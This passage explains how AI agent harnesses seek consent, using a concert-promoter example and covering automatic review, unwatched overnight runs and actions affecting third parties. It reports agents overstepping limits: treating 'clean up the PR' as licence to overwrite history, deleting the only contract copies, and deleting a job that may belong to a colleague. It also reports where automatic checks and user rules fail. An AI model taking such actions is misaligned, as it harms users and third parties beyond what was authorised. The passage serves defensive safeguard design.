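The commands in that experiment were plainly dangerous. Cases in which an agent goes slightly beyond what the user wanted are harder. In earlier tests by Anthropic, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions of this kind and mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history or, in the concert run, "wind up the event" as permission to delete the only copies of the supplier contracts.

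Anthropic accepts that auto mode does not replace careful human review of important systems, and still recommends that people check high-stakes changes themselves. An automatic check has access only to what a concert promoter typed, so it can lack information that an attentive promoter has, such as which concert she cancelled.

Rules that users write in advance can also reduce prompts, but they may protect less than people expect. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared them with approval of each action and with automatic review, in a simulated working day with 113 participants. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, the users' own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. A person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

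The evidence favours using both automatic checks and human consent. An automatic check can screen every call because it uses few resources and isn't subject to fatigue. The harness can then ask for consent only before the few irreversible actions that could cause a large loss, where a person's knowledge of what she meant matters most.

### When nobody is watching

Agents also run overnight, on a schedule or at another program's request, so the harness needs a reliable way to tell whether a person is there. Joshi treats a turn as watched only if the message that started it is marked as typed by a person, so text from another agent doesn't count. If nobody is watching, the harness can respond to a held call in three ways.

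| Response | When it fits | In the concert run |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The agent can do useful work without the call. | It leaves the folder in place and finishes the rest. |
| Queue | The call will still be right later. | The refunds wait until the promoter starts work at nine. |
| Let the request expire | The call will be wrong or useless after a certain time. | An email saying "tonight's concert is off" lapses when the doors open. |

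The harness should never treat silence as consent. A promoter who hasn't answered may be asleep, or the request may be in her spam folder. Under a rule such as "go ahead if nobody objects within an hour", the agent could issue $10,000 in refunds because her phone battery died before she saw the request. The delay windows used in staging also release effects by default, so they suit only actions that already have permission.

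For emails that can't wait, the promoter can name a second person who may answer, and have the harness contact that person after 30 minutes. She can also approve emails in advance, for instance by saying "if I cancel Friday's concert, send this text to everyone with an order for it".

Such a standing approval should name the tool, the recipients or amount, and an end date. Joshi keeps these approvals where the model can't change them. People often give much broader approvals. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to let any code run.

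An agent running overnight can also waste hours retrying blocked calls. After auto mode blocks three calls in a row or 20 in total, it prompts the user, or ends the program if no user is available.

### When the effect falls on somebody else

The promoter's click on "Allow" can't give the agent permission for something she has no right to do herself. Zhang and colleagues cite a standard legal definition of agency, in which an agent acts on behalf of a principal, here the promoter, and under the principal's control.

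| Action | Whose agreement the harness needs |
|---|---|
| Refund a buyer | The promoter's, since it is her money |
| Tell buyers that the concert is off | The promoter's |
| Charge a buyer's card again | That buyer's |
| Give the buyer list to another promoter | Normally each buyer's |
| Delete a folder shared with the concert hall | The hall's as well |

An agent may fail to detect that something belongs to another person. Anthropic describes a user who said "cancel my job" on a shared computer system. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been a colleague's. Auto mode's standard rules therefore block changes to shared resources and to jobs the agent didn't create. A harness can apply the same test by looking up the owner to determine whose consent is needed.

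Asking everyone affected is often impossible. The promoter can't make a cancellation depend on the consent of 200 fans, but she owes them accurate news and a way to report errors. A second reviewer can also help protect people who have no say. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act takes this approach to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions for police and border work, two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

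When an action requires another person's agreement, the harness has to record that person's answer separately from the promoter's. If the promoter wants to recharge the Saturday buyers whom the agent refunded by mistake, her approval lets the harness send them payment requests, but the harness may charge only the cards whose owners agreed.
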